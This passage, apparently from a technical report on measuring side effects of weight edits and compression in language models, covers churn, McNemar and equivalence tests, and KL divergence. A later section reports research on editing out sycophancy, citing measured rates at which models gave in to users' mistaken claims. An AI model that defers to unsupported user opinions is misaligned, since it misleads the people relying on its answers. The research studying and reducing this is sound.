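With 1,398 weights, the choice of positions was decisive. With about as many weights as Astra changed, random positions worked almost as well as chosen ones. Changing 0.016% of a model's weights is therefore enough to stop this behaviour almost regardless of where those weights are, provided that training sets their values. This means that the small size of an edit is no evidence that the editor has found where a behaviour is stored, though the result doesn't show that Astra's edit would have worked with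 random values.

Kundu found a simpler explanation for part of the gain in a replication with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude's edits raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%, partly by rescaling the model's final normalisation step. This rescaling shrinks all the token scores by the same factor, which makes the choice of tokens more random, just as raising the sampling temperature does. Halving the scores is the same as doubling the temperature. Rescaling alone raised the MATH-500 score to between 20.9% and 22.1% and accounted for nearly all of the gain on IFEval. Anyone editing a model's weights should therefore test whether changing an ordinary setting would produce the same gain. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, none of Claude's edits helped.

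Astra still improved the 0.8B model when Hu and colleagues barred changes to the final normalisation step. But three separate searches for a mathematics edit produced very different results. One changed 1,023 weights and gained 29.5 points on MATH-500, another changed about a million and gained 5.0, and the third changed nearly two million and gained 27.3. The edit with 1,023 weights also raised the model's score on SciBench, a test of scientific problem-solving, from 1.4% to 21.5%, higher than the 18.5% reached by the edit designed for SciBench.

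Large gains like these can hide a side effect, because the original model was failing for a reason unrelated to its mathematical ability. One way to check is to test the model where the unwanted behaviour doesn't occur. In Syed's tests with long reasoning mode switched off, the Qwen model scored 41.0% on MATH-500 before Astra's edit and 37.2% after it. A difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and the GSM8K score rose slightly, from 55.5% to 57.3%. If the MATH-500 loss is real, the edit that raised the headline score from 7.9% to 48.1% also made the model slightly worse at competition problems.

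## How much can a small change in accuracy prove?

Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 test questions correctly both before and after an edit. The edit may still have changed many of its answers, because new right answers can make up for new wrong ones. Here is an invented example:

| | Edited model right | Edited model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Original model wrong | 70 | 230 | 300 |
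| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

If b questions are newly wrong, c are newly right and n is the number of questions, then

net accuracy change = (c − b) / n and churn = (b + c) / n.

Here the net change is zero and the churn is 140 / 1,000 = 14%. The two accuracies alone determine the totals in the table but not the four numbers inside it, so they are consistent with any churn from 0% to 60%.

### Sampling error

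MMLU's questions are a sample of the possible questions about its subjects, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a model with accuracy p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p) / n). With an accuracy of 70% on MMLU's 14,042 questions, the standard error is 0.39 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so here it is 69.2% to 70.8%.

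If two models answered separate sets of questions, their errors would be independent and the squares of the standard errors would add up. The standard error of the difference would be √(0.39² + 0.39²) = 0.55 points. But an editor normally gives both models the same questions. Most of the chance variation then cancels, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores. Only the questions that changed contribute to the difference, and its standard error is

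√((churn − net change²) / n),

or simply √(churn / n) when the net change is zero.

| Score or difference on MMLU | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.39 points | ±0.76 |
| Two models, separate questions | 0.55 points | ±1.07 |
| Two models, same questions, 14% churn | 0.32 points | ±0.62 |
| Two models, same questions, 5% churn | 0.19 points | ±0.37 |

Test programs often print a standard error next to each score. Combining two of these errors as if the scores were independent can overstate the uncertainty, so a real loss could look like chance. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) calculate that with 50% accuracy and 10% churn, the uncertainty would be overstated by a factor of about 2.2.

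The standard error accounts only for the choice of questions, not for changes in software, prompt or token limit between the two runs.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether a difference in accuracy could be due to chance. It uses only the questions that changed. If the edit made the model neither better nor worse overall, each of these questions was equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

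(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

If 80 of 1,000 questions are newly wrong after the edit and 60 are newly right, accuracy has fallen by 2 points. The statistic is 20² / 140 = 2.86 and p is 0.09, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the 95% interval for the change runs from −4.3 to +0.3 points, so the edit could still have lowered accuracy by 4 points. With the same percentages on all of MMLU, 1,123 questions would be newly wrong and 843 newly right. The statistic would be about 40, and p would be less than one in a billion.

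A non-significant result can mean that the edit did no harm or that the test had too few questions to detect the harm. Researchers who want to report no harm could make a non-significant result more likely by using fewer questions.

Kübler and colleagues used a one-sided version of the test, which looks only for losses, on compressed models. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, most often through quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. They gave each version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 25,000 questions from six benchmarks:

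| Version | Churn | Net change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 1.3% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Original, on different hardware | 2.7% | +0.14 points | 0.92 |
| 8-bit numbers (FP8) | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and stored context | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 points | below 0.00001 |

Rerunning the unchanged model changed 1.3% of the results, because rounding errors depend on how the hardware schedules the work. The smallest loss that the researchers counted as detected was 0.29 points, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its p-value was 0.025, and it was one of 17 comparisons, so it is much weaker evidence than the 0.79-point loss.

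An average over six benchmarks can miss a loss on one of them. Kübler and colleagues also tested the benchmark with the clearest drop on its own, correcting for having picked the worst one. When they stored only the weights of the 8B model in 8 bits, the loss over all the questions was 0.11 points (p = 0.21), but the single-benchmark test gave p = 0.014.

Trivial changes to the prompt can cause as much churn as compression. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) changed only the date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. With a date in the year 8136, seven of SmolLM3-3B's answers to 96 MMLU questions changed from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, a churn of 18% and a gain of 3 points (p = 0.63). With a date in the year 3846, 36 of Llama-3.1-8B's answers changed from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. In *perturber* (2026), replacing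 a word in each question of a science test with one that people often confuse with it changed around fifty answers per model but hardly changed accuracy.

An editor should therefore keep the prompt identical and run the original model twice to see how much churn occurs without an edit. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a study of compression that counts only the churn above this background level.

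### How to test for equivalence

To show that an edit did little harm, an editor needs to start by assuming that accuracy changed by at least the equivalence margin, then use the data to rule this out. The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) does this with one test to rule out a loss of that size and another to rule out a gain. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed only if the 90% confidence interval for the net change lies entirely within the margin.

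In the first table, the net change is zero and the standard error is √(0.14 / 1,000) = 1.18 points, so the 90% interval is ±1.95 points. This is barely narrow enough to establish equivalence within 2 points. One more newly wrong answer would have extended the interval to −2.05 points, and the test would have failed.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many questions such a test needs:

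n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √churn / margin)².

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level. The 0.842 is meant to give the test 80% power, which is the probability of establishing equivalence when the true difference is zero. In fact it gives only 60%. Each of the two one-sided tests fails 20% of the time, and they fail on different occasions, so at least one fails 40% of the time. For 80% power, the second number has to be 1.282. With a churn of 14%, the typical figure that Singh found for MMLU, the requirements are:

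| Equivalence margin | Questions needed, Singh's formula | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,164 | 2,998 |
| 1 point | 8,656 | 11,990 |
| 0.5 points | about 34,600 | about 48,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. By either calculation, a half-point margin requires more questions than MMLU has. At this churn, the full test can establish equivalence to within about 0.9 points.

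These figures assume that the edit has no true effect on accuracy. If the true effect is a 1-point drop, only 1 point of a 2-point margin is left, and the editor needs about 8,700 questions. The formula's 80% is then correct, because only the test for a loss is likely to fail.

The number of questions required depends on churn, not on how hard the questions are. GPQA, a very difficult science test, had a typical churn of 4.8%, so by Singh's formula it needs only 749 questions for a 2-point margin. But the full test has fewer questions than that.

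The margin depends on how large a loss would matter, which statistics cannot determine. A 2-point loss is more serious for a model that starts close to chance. Whoever edits the model also has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can always be made just wide enough for the edit to pass.

Equivalence tests are rare in research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge or skills from models. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026), a study of image classifiers, set its equivalence margin at roughly 3 to 4 points, about the variation between training runs with different random seeds. This is better than no margin, but it gives noisier experiments more generous margins.

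*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) used TOST, an equivalence test, to compare language models before and after unlearning. On text that the models were supposed to retain, the test didn't show equivalence within 0.1 for any measure, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case the similarity score fell from 0.98 to 0.79, which looks like a real change, but in another it fell only from 1.0 to 0.979. TOST can fail on small samples even when two models are practically the same, so a failed test doesn't prove that they differ.

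### What compressed models show about churn

The best measurements of churn come from compressed models. The results may not carry over to weight edits that suppress a behaviour, because quantization changes nearly every weight slightly without targeting any behaviour. But in both cases, the researcher wants to show that the modified model still works as well as the original.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced churn as a measure of compression under the name "flips". These are some of their results on MMLU:

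| Model and type of compression | Original accuracy | Net change | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, 8-bit weights | 63.2% | −0.01 points | 0.3% |
| Yi-6B-Chat, 8-bit weights and activations | 63.0% | 0.00 points | 3.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, 4-bit weights | 53.5% | −0.14 points | 6.5% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, 4-bit weights and activations | 63.2% | −0.78 points | 5.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 8-bit weights and activations | 47.2% | −2.36 points | 13.6% |

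The first three models would look equally unaffected if judged by accuracy alone, although their churn differs about twentyfold. Flips also leave out switches from one wrong answer to another. Counting these would have raised the MMLU figures by about 43%.

Gains and losses nearly balance, even though a right answer becomes wrong if the model switches to any of three other options, while a wrong answer becomes right only if it switches to one particular option. Dutta and colleagues explain this by how close the decisions were. The 70B Llama model's most probable option led the runner-up by an average of 0.76 in probability when the answer was right but only 0.43 when it was wrong, so small disturbances change wrong answers more often.

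In the 4-bit version of that model, 5.0% of right answers and 13.2% of wrong ones changed. The churn and net change in the table imply that about half of the changed wrong answers became right. Switching to another option at random would have made a third of them right, so the correct option was often the model's second choice.

Pruning sets weights to zero, so it is closer to a weight edit than quantization is. When Dutta and colleagues pruned Llama-2-13B with Wanda, churn rose steadily with the share of weights removed, while accuracy barely changed at first. Removing the last few layers had a similar effect.

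### How large is churn compared with the net change?

Singh's August 2026 audit covers 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed models of 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. Each compares one pair of models on one benchmark or part of one. The median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net change of 2.2 points, ignoring direction. This ratio was almost the same for compressed models that volunteers made from 2023-era models and for newer compressed models from a single company, although the newer ones had only about a third of the churn.

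The two models had the same score in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they differed on individual questions. In the most extreme case, an MMLU subject with 198 questions, the edited model missed 34 that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 34 that the original had missed.

An editor can't estimate churn by multiplying a net change by five, because the ratio depends on the number of questions. Many of the comparisons used small sets of questions, where chance alone produces a sizeable net change. With 200 questions and 14% churn, the average size of the net change is about 2 points even if the true change is zero. A larger benchmark would reduce the chance part of the net change but not the churn, so the ratio would rise.

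About 70% of the comparisons neither found a significant difference nor established equivalence within 2 points, which left it unclear whether compression had done any harm. Among the older models, 26.5% of comparisons found a significant difference and 4.9% established equivalence. Among the newer ones, the figures were 6.1% and 17.2%. Singh's counts also imply that 11 comparisons did both, which is possible because a large enough test can show that a loss is real but smaller than 2 points.

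Singh also examined 16 claims, from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation, that a compressed model was practically as good as the original. Singh does not call any of them false, but none declared a margin in advance or came with the question-by-question results needed to check the claim. Five reported too little for Singh to assess the size of the test. Ten of the other eleven had enough questions for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula, so missing information was a more common problem than small samples.

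Comparing two compressed models with each other is harder still. Singh compressed four models to 4 bits with two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights. In the most extreme case, the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 GSM8K problems, but 17.7% of the problems were solved by only one of the two versions. In five of eight comparisons, changing the random sample of text changed which method scored higher. A weight edit also depends on samples (the target set and the preservation set), so anyone comparing two editing methods should repeat both with several samples.

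The scoring rule can affect a score more than the compression does. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from the same text, one model's GSM8K score rose from 0.232 to 0.566.

Singh proposes that researchers who claim equivalence do five things:

- declare a margin
- run a paired equivalence test at that margin
- report churn next to the net change
- state how many questions they used and how many the test required
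- publish the result for every question

The last item is easy, since the results for a few thousand questions take up only a few megabytes, and it would let readers do the second and third themselves.

### Is churn itself a side effect?

Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should behave like the original, so churn is a problem even when accuracy stays the same. As evidence, they compared written answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part prompts that GPT-4 scores out of 10. The 70B Llama model's score fell from 7.43 to 7.02 in the 4-bit version, although its MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point. The 4-bit version also failed to start a story with the sentence the prompt required. But the 13B model's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81 after the same compression. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to scoring noise, which could also explain some of the losses.

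Kübler and colleagues object that churn occurs even when the model has not changed, and that there is no principled threshold for acceptable churn. In their table, two versions of Llama have almost the same churn (8.7% and 9.0%), but only one lost accuracy.

Accuracy shows whether the edited model is worse on average, while churn shows how often it performs differently from the original. Churn matters to anyone who has tested the original model on particular tasks and relies on those results. But many of the changed answers were close calls that the original model may have got right by luck, so if 7% of answers are newly wrong, the model has not necessarily forgotten 7% of what it knew.

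The choice of questions also affects the churn a test measures. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared two versions of a Llama model by asking each question ten times. The older version almost always failed on 454 questions. The newer version did clearly better on 163 of these and worse on none. The older version almost always succeeded on 187 others, and the newer version did worse on 105 of these and better on none. This is partly unavoidable, because a score near the top has little room to rise. A test made up only of questions the original model got right would therefore show all of an edit's losses and none of its gains.

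### Measuring distance with KL divergence

Churn registers a change only when it turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the model's probabilities have changed:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)).

P and Q are the original and edited models' probabilities, and the sum runs over all possible answers or tokens. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Here are two invented questions:

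| | Original: A, B, C, D | Edited: A, B, C, D | KL divergence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | A → B |
| Question 2 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.35, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.27 | A → A |

The edit changes the model's answer only on the first question, but it shifts the probabilities more on the second. The same shift might change the answer on a slightly different question.

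KL divergence and churn ranked the compressed models that Dutta and colleagues tested on MMLU almost identically, with a correlation of 0.981. Churn can therefore serve as a rough substitute when the probabilities are not available. KL divergence doesn't show whether a change is an improvement, and a value such as 0.1 means little without a comparison. A weight edit should produce a large KL divergence on the target set and a small one on everything else, so an editor can compare those two values, or compare the edit with a random control.

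Perplexity is less suitable for this purpose because higher probabilities on some tokens can cancel out lower ones on others. Dutta and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to the logarithms of Llama-2-13B-Chat's token probabilities. Perplexity stayed at 5.70, while the share of tokens the model would have predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. In this artificial case, perplexity could stay the same only because the noisy values, unlike a real model's probabilities, did not have to add up to 1. An edit to the model's weights that did this much damage would almost certainly raise perplexity.

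### Do sparse edits cause less churn?

Studies of edits that suppress a behaviour usually report only the accuracy before and after the edit, which often isn't enough to judge the result. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) removed a direction linked to refusal from six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 1,000 MMLU questions. Five models' scores changed by at most 0.7 points, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 74.7% to 72.6%. The paper concludes that general capability is intact.

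For Qwen3-32B, that conclusion depends on the churn, which the paper doesn't report. A net loss of 21 questions would be significant with 5% churn (p = 0.003) but not with 14% (p = 0.08). Removing a random direction instead changed the six scores by at most 0.6 points, which suggests the loss in Qwen3-32B was real.

Smaller tests can rule out only larger changes in accuracy. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used 500 questions from five MMLU subjects to check models after removing directions linked to stereotyped personalisation. A test of this size can show only that accuracy changed by less than about 5 points if churn is 14%, or less than about 3 points if churn is 5%.

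Churn can be roughly estimated for one neuron edit. When Cavus and colleagues zeroed seven H-Neurons in MedGemma 4B, accuracy fell by 0.9 points (p = 0.026, McNemar's test). If they pooled all five runs of 500 questions for the test, about 22 more answers became wrong than became right, and the p-value implies that about 100 of the 2,500 answers changed, a churn of 4%. If they used a single run, churn was only about 1%. Both figures are well below the audit's median of 12% for compressed models, but they come from one small edit tested on one kind of question.

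Sparse edits are likely to cause low churn. Quantization slightly disturbs every calculation, while zeroing seven neurons leaves all the other weights unchanged. If those neurons are inactive on a question, the model's output hardly changes.

But the number of edited weights is a poor guide to how much the output changes, as super weights show. *RACE* (2026) suppressed the feed-forward neurons most closely linked to programming in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and measured accuracy on two programming tests:

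| Neurons suppressed in each layer | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 82.3% |
| 0.1% | 82.9% | 75.9% |
| 0.25% | 75.6% | 64.3% |
| 0.5% | 40.2% | 59.3% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 3.2% |

Churn can't be smaller than the net change, so even the smallest edit must have caused at least 6% churn on MBPP+. On HumanEval+, the same edit caused a net loss of one problem. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) found that Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B began to lose accuracy on legal tasks when between 10 and 100 top-ranked neurons were suppressed. Both studies measured the skill they had used to choose the neurons, so they don't show how much churn to expect on unrelated questions.

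An edit may also push answers mostly in one direction, so gains and losses would not cancel as they do after compression. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed 16 internal features that a Gemma model used to judge statements true or false. The model's verdict changed from true to false 61 times and from false to true only seven times. In another test, removing 96 features changed 31% of the verdicts, but removing all 126 changed only 10%, so a larger edit doesn't always change more verdicts.

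*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) compared removing a chosen set of feed-forward components with removing random sets. In a Qwen model, removing the chosen set changed the sign of the answer in 24 determinant problems, compared with an average of 2.1 for random sets. The numbers were 22 and 5.5 for a Gemma model and 11 and 4.0 for a Mistral model. In a Phi model, the chosen set did no better than chance. The changes in the Mistral model occurred where it had only a modest preference for the original sign. Compression, similarly, mostly changes answers that the model only slightly favoured over the alternatives.

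A sparse edit is therefore likely to cause mostly one-sided changes near its target, which McNemar's test can detect easily. On unrelated questions, its effect may be more like the noise from compression, where gains and losses largely cancel. If as few as 4% of those answers switch between right and wrong, about 860 questions are enough to show that accuracy is equivalent within 2 points at 80% power, and testing on all of MMLU could show equivalence within half a point.

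## What can an edited model lose while its MMLU score holds?

An edit can pass an equivalence test on all of MMLU after destroying an ability. The damage may affect so few questions that the average barely moves. The edit may add a small risk of error at every token, which hardly matters for a one-letter answer but can ruin a long one. Or MMLU may not test the ability at all, in which case adding more questions of the same kind won't reveal the loss.

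### One subject among 57

Take a subject with 100 questions, such as abstract algebra, and suppose an edit lowers accuracy in it from 80% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The model loses 55 correct answers out of 14,042, so its MMLU score falls by

55 / 14,042 = 0.39 percentage points.

If the software averages over subjects instead of questions, the fall is 55 / 57 = 0.96 points.

If the score falls by 0.39 points with 14% churn, the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.91 to +0.13 points. The fall is not statistically significant, and the edit passes an equivalence test with a 1-point margin. With a 2-point margin, an edit could reduce accuracy on three such subjects to chance and still pass.

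A loss this concentrated is most likely when the edit targets one topic. For example, after Orgad and colleagues edited Llama to suppress harmful answers, it refused 70% of harmless finance questions. An edit against dangerous chemistry could similarly lower the model's scores on MMLU's chemistry subjects and little else.

Comparing the two models subject by subject would reveal the loss. If 60 algebra answers became wrong and five became right, McNemar's statistic for that subject would be 55² / 65 = 46.5, above the threshold of 3.84. But an editor who checks all 57 subjects will also get false alarms. If every subject had 100 questions and 14% churn, the standard error would be 3.7 points, and about three subjects would move by more than 7 points by chance. Correcting for 57 comparisons raises the threshold to about 11, which a subject of this size would reach only by losing roughly 13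 points. An editor can detect smaller losses by naming the few subjects closest to the target before running the test, since fewer comparisons need a smaller correction.

### Shifts that cancel out

An average can also stay the same when gains in one group of answers offset losses in another. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, compressed three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 11 quantization and pruning methods and looked for such shifts. They used perplexity and tests of facts and bias, not MMLU, but changes can cancel out in an MMLU average in the same way.

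WinoBias, one of the tests Wu and colleagues used, pairs sentences that link an occupation to a male or female pronoun. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped version. When they used OmniQuant to store the weights of Llama-3.1-8B in 3 bits, the score rose by about 6 points for male pronouns and fell by about 4 for female ones, so the overall score hardly changed. After they removed 15% of the model's layers, the score rose by about 7 points for male pronouns and fell by about 9 for female ones.

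Scores for single occupations moved much further. With half of Llama's weights set to zero, the preference for the stereotyped version fell by 53.1 points for "secretary", while the overall score fell by 2.2. The "secretary" estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −77.7 to −14.1, and it stands out partly because the researchers picked the most extreme of many groups. The same edit raised the model's perplexity from 7.1 to 43.4, so the damage would have been obvious. The 3-bit case is more instructive because perplexity rose only to 9.5.

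Reporting a score and confidence interval for each group would reveal shifts of this kind. Separate scores matter for weight edits too, because Martra and colleagues' neuron edits also pushed bias in both directions.

### Common and rare facts

Averages over factual questions can hide which facts a model has forgotten. Wu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and sorted them by how many views each subject's Wikipedia page had received. They then split the questions into three equal groups and calculated retention in each. Their main measure was

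retention shift = retention in the group − retention overall.

If a model keeps 80% of its accuracy overall but only 75% on the most popular subjects, the shift for that group is −5 points.

On PopQA, compressed models lost a larger share of their accuracy on questions about popular subjects than on questions about obscure ones. The group with the least popular subjects had a positive shift in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting, and the most popular group had a negative shift in 92. The models still answered questions about popular subjects more accurately in most settings.

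The size of the effect depended on the method. With three common ways of storing weights in 4 bits, no shift exceeded 5.3 points. When pruning removed half the weights in a fixed pattern, the least popular group kept 23 to 40 points more of its accuracy than the model did overall, and the most popular group kept 4 to 14 points less.

Guessing may explain part of this. A model that has stored no facts about an obscure politician can still answer "politician" when asked for the person's occupation, and it can probably still do so after compression. Suppose guesses like this supply 10 percentage points of accuracy in every group and survive compression, while the model loses half of the facts it had stored. A popular group would fall from 50% to 30%, retaining 60% of its accuracy. An obscure group would fall from 20% to 15%, retaining 75%. The obscure facts would seem better preserved even though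 the model had lost half of its stored facts in both groups.

A second test, Head-to-Tail, gave a weaker version of the same result. Retention was higher for the least popular group than for the most popular one in 82 of 105 combinations, and the most popular group had a negative shift in only 49.

Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit had the opposite effect, with much heavier losses on rare facts than on common ones. The two results are compatible because they rest on different definitions of "rare". Merullo and colleagues ranked relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive, while PopQA's groups are based on how popular the subject is. The chief executive of a famous company is a rare kind of fact about a popular subject. The curvature edit is also designed to remove directions that the model seldom uses on typical text, whereas ordinary compression has no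 such aim. An editor therefore can't use the compression results to predict which facts a weight edit will damage.

A test that would settle this should ask the model to recall facts without a source or a list of options, report accuracy by both popularity and type of relation, and count the facts the model has newly lost. Even mild compression made 22% to 35% of previously correct PopQA answers wrong. When Wu and colleagues removed 5% of the layers, the loss was 19% in the least popular group and 38% to 40% in the other two.

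Users would often get little warning of these errors. With mild to moderate compression, the models' median confidence in their newly wrong answers was about 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, after adjustment to match how often answers at each confidence level were correct. Expected calibration error, the usual measure of how well confidence matches accuracy, can also mislead. It improved most in some of the collapsed models, because a model with almost no confidence and almost no correct answers is almost perfectly calibrated.

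### Errors in long answers

On MMLU, a model needs to produce only one letter. Suppose an edit gives every token a 0.1% chance of an error from which the answer cannot recover. A one-token answer survives 99.9% of the time. A 300-token solution to a mathematics problem survives only if all 300 tokens do, which has a probability of

0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.74.

A model that scored 80% on both tests before the edit would score 79.9% on MMLU and about 59% on the mathematics problems after it. If the solutions were 1,000 tokens long, only 37% of those that were correct before the edit would still be correct.

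The calculation assumes that every token carries the same risk and that errors are independent, which real errors are not. Suppose all the errors fall on the hardest tenth of the problems, where each token has a 1% risk. The average risk per token is still 0.1%, but about 90% of all solutions survive, because most of the errors occur in solutions that another error has already ruined. A model may also notice a mistake and correct it. The 74% figure therefore illustrates how small errors can accumulate and is not a forecast for a particular edit.

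Some earlier results fit this explanation. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B had lost 3% of its MMLU score and 32% of its GSM8K score. After the curvature edit, a model worked out every intermediate number in a problem about sheep and then got the final sum wrong. But GSM8K differs from MMLU in subject as well as answer length, so an edit that damaged arithmetic would produce the same results.

To separate the two, an editor could score the same mathematics problems twice, once as written solutions and once as multiple-choice questions answered without working. If only the written score falls, the damage builds up over the answer. The editor could also group the problems by the length of the original model's solutions. If 300-token solutions have a retention of 74% and errors are independent, 600-token solutions should have a retention of about 0.74² = 55%.

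### When two benchmarks disagree

In *THESIS-MoE*, Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy in three mixture-of-experts models. One of their edits retained 92% to 99% of the MMLU score but only 65% to 75% of the GSM8K score. They scored GSM8K as a multiple-choice test and edited the activations only at the position where the model chooses its answer, so the drop cannot come from errors building up over a long solution.

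The edits were a form of steering, so they acted only at run time. Hassani and colleagues first compared each model's activations on the same question with and without a statement of the user's opinion. The average difference gave a direction d for the stated belief. They then tried two ways of removing it from the output o of selected components:

- constant edit: o′ = o − c‖d‖ d̂
- conditional edit: o′ = o − c(o·d̂) d̂

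Here d̂ is d scaled to length 1, and c sets the strength. The constant edit subtracts the same amount from every output, while the amount the conditional edit subtracts depends on how much of the direction is present. With d = (0, 2) and c = 1, the constant edit turns an output of (3, 0.1) into (3, −1.9), and the conditional edit turns it into (3, 0). The constant edit creates a strong signal against the user's opinion in an output that hardly reflected that opinion.

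With c = 1, the conditional edit is the same projection that an editor can store in the weights. A stored version would act on every token, though, so its side effects could be quite different.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers calculated how far the user's stated opinion shifted the model's preference towards the matching option. The table shows how much of this shift each edit removed, and the retention on both benchmarks:

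| Model | Edit | Shift removed | MMLU retention | GSM8K retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Constant | 42% | 92% | 72% |
| | Conditional | 77% | 86% | 100% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Constant | 31% | 93% | 65% |
| | Conditional | 87% | 85% | 92% |
| Granite | Constant | 38% | 99% | 75% |
| | Conditional | 60% | 80% | 103% |

In all three models, the constant edit looks safer on MMLU alone, while the conditional edit looks safer on GSM8K alone. Hassani and colleagues say the conditional methods generally keep MMLU near its original level, but this understates a loss of 14% to 20%, which would be larger after correcting for guessing.

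The cause of the reversal is unclear. The conditional edit may remove something the model needs to answer MMLU questions, or the edits may change which option letter a model favours when it is unsure. Shuffling the options would test the second explanation. Running both benchmarks reveals these losses, but neither score predicts the other.

### Less deference, but also less correction

An MMLU prompt contains a question and four options but no claim from a user about the answer, so the score doesn't measure how a model responds to such claims. This matters most for edits against sycophancy. A model that always ignored users' claims would never defer to a mistaken user, and its MMLU score would not fall, but it would also ignore users who had better information than it did.

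Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy about facts is part of a broader process, in-context updating, in which a model revises its answer because of information in the prompt. Updating is helpful when the information is good, and it becomes sycophancy when the model gives too much weight to an unsupported opinion. They tested whether an edit can remove the sycophancy without also removing the helpful updating.

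The researchers edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with B-TAP, which uses gradients to estimate how much zeroing each weight would suppress a behaviour. The target set for each model had 512 examples in which the model first answered a multiple-choice question correctly and then gave in to the user. The user suggested a wrong answer in half of these examples and doubted the right one without offering an alternative in the rest. The preservation set also had 512 examples, divided between general instructions and factual questions without any claim from the user. The researchers left claims from outside sources out of both sets so that they could later test whether the edit affected responses to such claims.

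In each weight matrix, they protected the 0.005% of weights that mattered most for the preservation set. They then ranked the remaining weights within each matrix and zeroed the 1,000 highest-ranked weights across the whole model, about one in ten million.

The next table shows how often each model gave in to the user before and after the edit:

| Situation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
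| New questions, same wording as in the target set | 57.4% → 37.5% | 51.3% → 29.4% |
| Questions from another dataset, same wording | 58.9% → 39.0% | 52.4% → 31.7% |
| User hopes for a particular answer | 57.7% → 38.7% | 73.6% → 36.0% |
| User objects after the model has answered | 84.7% → 48.6% | 38.1% → 14.8% |
| User gives a reason for the wrong answer | 89.7% → 55.4% | 72.1% → 45.5% |

The edit carried over to new questions and to kinds of pressure absent from the target set. But Llama still gave in to more than half of the arguments, even though these were empty assurances, such as a claim that the wording ruled out the other choices. As a control, Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 random weights, matched to those in the real edit by size and by number per matrix. This changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

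The edit also did not consistently reduce other forms of sycophancy. Llama's feedback on users' work stayed about as positive as before (49.9% against 49.4%), and Qwen's became slightly more positive.

### What the standard benchmarks showed

Shapira and colleagues tested general ability on twelve tasks and conclude that it was largely intact. These are some of the results:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
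|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.0% → 57.7% | 67.9% → 64.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.4% → 47.8% | 45.6% → 43.9% |
| TriviaQA | 62.4% → 61.6% | 39.6% → 40.2% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 77.6% → 74.4% | 84.8% → 84.0% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 64.0% → 64.6% | 40.9% → 37.2% |

This is a fair summary for Llama, but Qwen's MMLU score fell by 3.6 points, compared with 0.4 for the random edit. Qwen kept about 92% of its margin above chance. A fall of this size would be very unlikely to arise by chance on the full set of MMLU questions, but it is borderline on a sample of 500 with 14% churn.

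The suite had no test of long mathematical solutions. Errors that build up over an answer could still show up in its two programming tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the model writes whole functions. Llama's scores on these changed by at most about a point, while Qwen's fell by 3.7 and 1.8 points. The larger fall is only six problems, so it could easily be due to chance.

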